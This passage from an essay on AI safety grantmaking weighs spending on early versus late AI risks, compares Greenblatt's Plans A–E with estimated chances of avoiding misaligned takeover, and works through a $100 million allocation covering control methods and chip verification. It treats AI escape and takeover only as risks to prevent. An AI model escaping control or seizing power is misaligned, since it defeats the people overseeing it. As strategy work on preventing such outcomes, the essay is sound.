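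Cotton-Barratt also wants political work now, to prepare governments and companies to accept high safety costs later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives good reasons not to leave this work to advanced AI. Treaties and new institutions can take years, and superintelligence might not speed up negotiations much. Politicians and chief executives also serve for years, so whoever is in charge at the start of an intelligence explosion may still be in charge when the important decisions come.

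An agreement is also easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. The United States or China might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it. A country that already has superintelligence no longer has that reason to share.

Other problems can wait. Searching by hand for new drugs is a poor investment if AI will soon do it far better, and preparing now for advanced nanotechnology has limited value. Sometimes the best early step is to postpone the problem. For instance, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, and work out how to govern space later, when they have better advice.

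All this assumes that the later AI is aligned, so alignment work can't be postponed in the same way. Early transformative AI might do part of that work, but people would still need ways to check it. A funder concerned with both stages can therefore reasonably postpone drug discovery, but not work on methods for checking alignment research done by AI.

### Work that helps on both views

Some work seems useful no matter when risk peaks, and funding it would avoid much of this calculation. The usual candidates are verification, security, lead time and forecasting, though the case for some is stronger than for others.

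Verification has the strongest case for funding, because the same chip-monitoring equipment could serve both a waiting period now and a treaty later. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo estimated that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* notes that AI could do much of the development, because one team can test what another has built by trying to defeat it.

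How useful verification is depends on whether governments want to use it and how much it misses. Hamamoto cites the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the untraced chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A halt meant to last longer than that would need better verification.

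Security prevents theft and escape at the early stage, but its main benefit at the late stage is protecting a careful developer's lead. That benefit disappears if the developer is careless or uses the lead only to build superintelligence sooner. Security grants are therefore safest when they pay for methods that any company or government can adopt.

The case for lead time is the weakest, because it depends on how the developer gains the lead and uses it. Redwood Research's essay on handover says that rushing handover poses huge risks and that more time would be highly preferable. A company that gains three months by slowing its rivals and spends them on safety helps on both views. But a country that gains the same three months by racing may damage its chances of cooperating later. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* argues that cooperative development can still turn into a moratorium,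 while a country that has sought a unilateral advantage will find it far harder to change course.

Forecasting is cheap and can change how a funder divides a budget. Moving a funder's credence in the early-risk view from 50% to 75% shifts 14% of the ideal world budget. Forethought thinks people have neglected which changes AI will bring first, though the answer could matter as much as when powerful AI arrives. If AI greatly improved how people reason and coordinate before it could do AI research alone, ambitious agreements would become more realistic. A forecast that nobody would act on is worth very little, so before paying for a forecast, a funder should write down the decision it might change.

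### When one safeguard weakens another

A measure can reduce one danger and increase another. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes a tension between controlling AI and distributing it. Restricting powerful models to governments and a few trusted companies may prevent misuse, but it also gives them more power over everyone else. Distributing AI widely limits that concentration of power but may make misuse easier. Barak prefers narrow restrictions aimed at dangers people can measure.

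A grant to keep algorithms secret would help a careful company that is trying to stay ahead, because leaks would shorten its lead. But it would obstruct the international agreement that the AI Futures Project recommends, under which developers would publish nearly all their research so that rivals and auditors could spot dangerous practices. Protecting model weights is useful in both situations.

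Publishing algorithms also makes an agreement harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a method once it is public. The project would therefore steer progress towards larger data centres, which governments could destroy if the agreement collapsed. The plan is coherent, but it would require a great deal from governments, and publishing the algorithms without controlling the chips could be worse than doing nothing.

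### How political will changes the mix

The right mix depends on how much time governments and companies will give to safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes five levels of political will. The lead times in the table come from a machine-written abstract of the essay. The table also shows Lifland's survival estimates from 2026 and, in the last column, the range across five members of the AI Futures Project team, both as reported by Hamamoto.

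| Plan | Who makes room for safety | Time gained | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | many countries, under a verified agreement | about 10 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | the US government | 1–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | the leading company | 2–9 months | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | a small team inside a company | almost none | 25% | 25–50% |
| E | almost nobody | none | no estimate | no estimate |

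The plans changed somewhat between the two years. By 2026, Plan B involved sabotaging China's AI programme to gain time, which risks war. Hamamoto also lists a version of Plan C with domestic regulation, and Lifland gives that version a 45% chance of avoiding takeover.

The estimates are very rough, though they agree much more on the ranking of the plans than on the numbers. The abstract gives a 7% risk of takeover under Plan A, while Lifland's figure implies 28%. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. For Plan D, the team's estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt).

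Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Lifland's figures allow a rough check. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 points. Making Plan D itself one point safer would raise it by 0.25 to 0.5 points, depending on how likely Plan D is. So a campaign that makes an agreement one percentage point more likely reduces takeover risk about as much as research that makes an unregulated race one or two points safer. Neither is obviously easier, which is a reason to fund both.

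Under Plan D, a safeguard has to be easy enough for a company in a hurry to adopt. AI control fits this requirement well, but a theory that needs ten more years of work does not. Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A, so theory is far more likely to prove useful under Plan A. Under Plan E, hardly anyone would use a new safeguard, and the abstract recommends building political will instead.

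A funder doesn't have to know which plan will happen. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt says the core of Plan A, verification and very strong transparency, would achieve quite a lot even if governments implemented it badly. Soares, who favours a complete shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction.

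### An allocation of $100 million

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend over three years. It gives the two views equal credence, uses the risks from the first table with the 80% figure, and thinks the two stages are equally tractable. It assumes that early work does not help with the late stage, and that everyone else outside the AI companies will spend $300 million, half on each stage. The $300 million figure is invented, so a real funder would need to replace it.

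1. With the foundation's money, total spending is $400 million, and the rule puts 45% of it, or about $180 million, into the early stage.
2. Other funders supply $150 million of that, leaving the foundation to add about $30 million.
3. The remaining $70 million goes to the late stage.

The allocation below keeps close to those proportions, counting work that helps on both views as half early and half late.

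| Work | Amount | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control methods, each tested unchanged on the next generation of models | $15m | $15m | |
| Verification equipment, chip tracking and security | $20m | $10m | $10m |
| Measuring and forecasting AI progress | $5m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Policy work towards a slowdown or halt | $25m | | $25m |
| Tasks with known answers, to test AI that does alignment research | $10m | | $10m |
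| Theory, spread over programmes with different assumptions | $15m | | $15m |
| Reserve | $10m | | |

The rule determines only the balance between the stages, so the amounts within each stage are a matter of judgement. Policy gets more than theory because it would keep more of its value if the bleakest version of the late-risk view is right. The theory groups are also small, and $5 million a year is already a lot for them to spend.

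Because the foundation controls only a quarter of the total, modest changes in the assumptions have very large effects on its own budget.

| Changed assumption | Ideal early share for the world | Foundation's early spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | about $30m |
| 75% credence in the early-risk view | 59% | $87m |
| 25% credence in the early-risk view | 27% | nothing |
| Others spend $180m on the early stage and $120m on the late stage | 45% | nothing |
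| Early work helps the late stage half as much as late work does | 57% | $77m |
| Late-stage risk of 99% on the late-risk view | 69% | all $100m, apart from work on a halt |

The $30 million is a rough estimate. The table gives good reason to find out what other funders are doing before making any grants, and to test whether control methods carry over to stronger models, since either answer could change the allocation by tens of millions of dollars. It also supports funding verification and security, which keep much of their value when the estimates change.

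The foundation could set three conditions for spending its $10 million reserve. If control methods fail on the next generation of models, the money goes to late-stage work. If they keep working for two generations, it goes to early work. If the United States and China begin negotiating limits on training, it goes to verification, whatever tests of the control methods have found. If none of these has happened after 18 months, the foundation should spend the reserve in the original proportions, because the early stage could end while it waits for a better moment.
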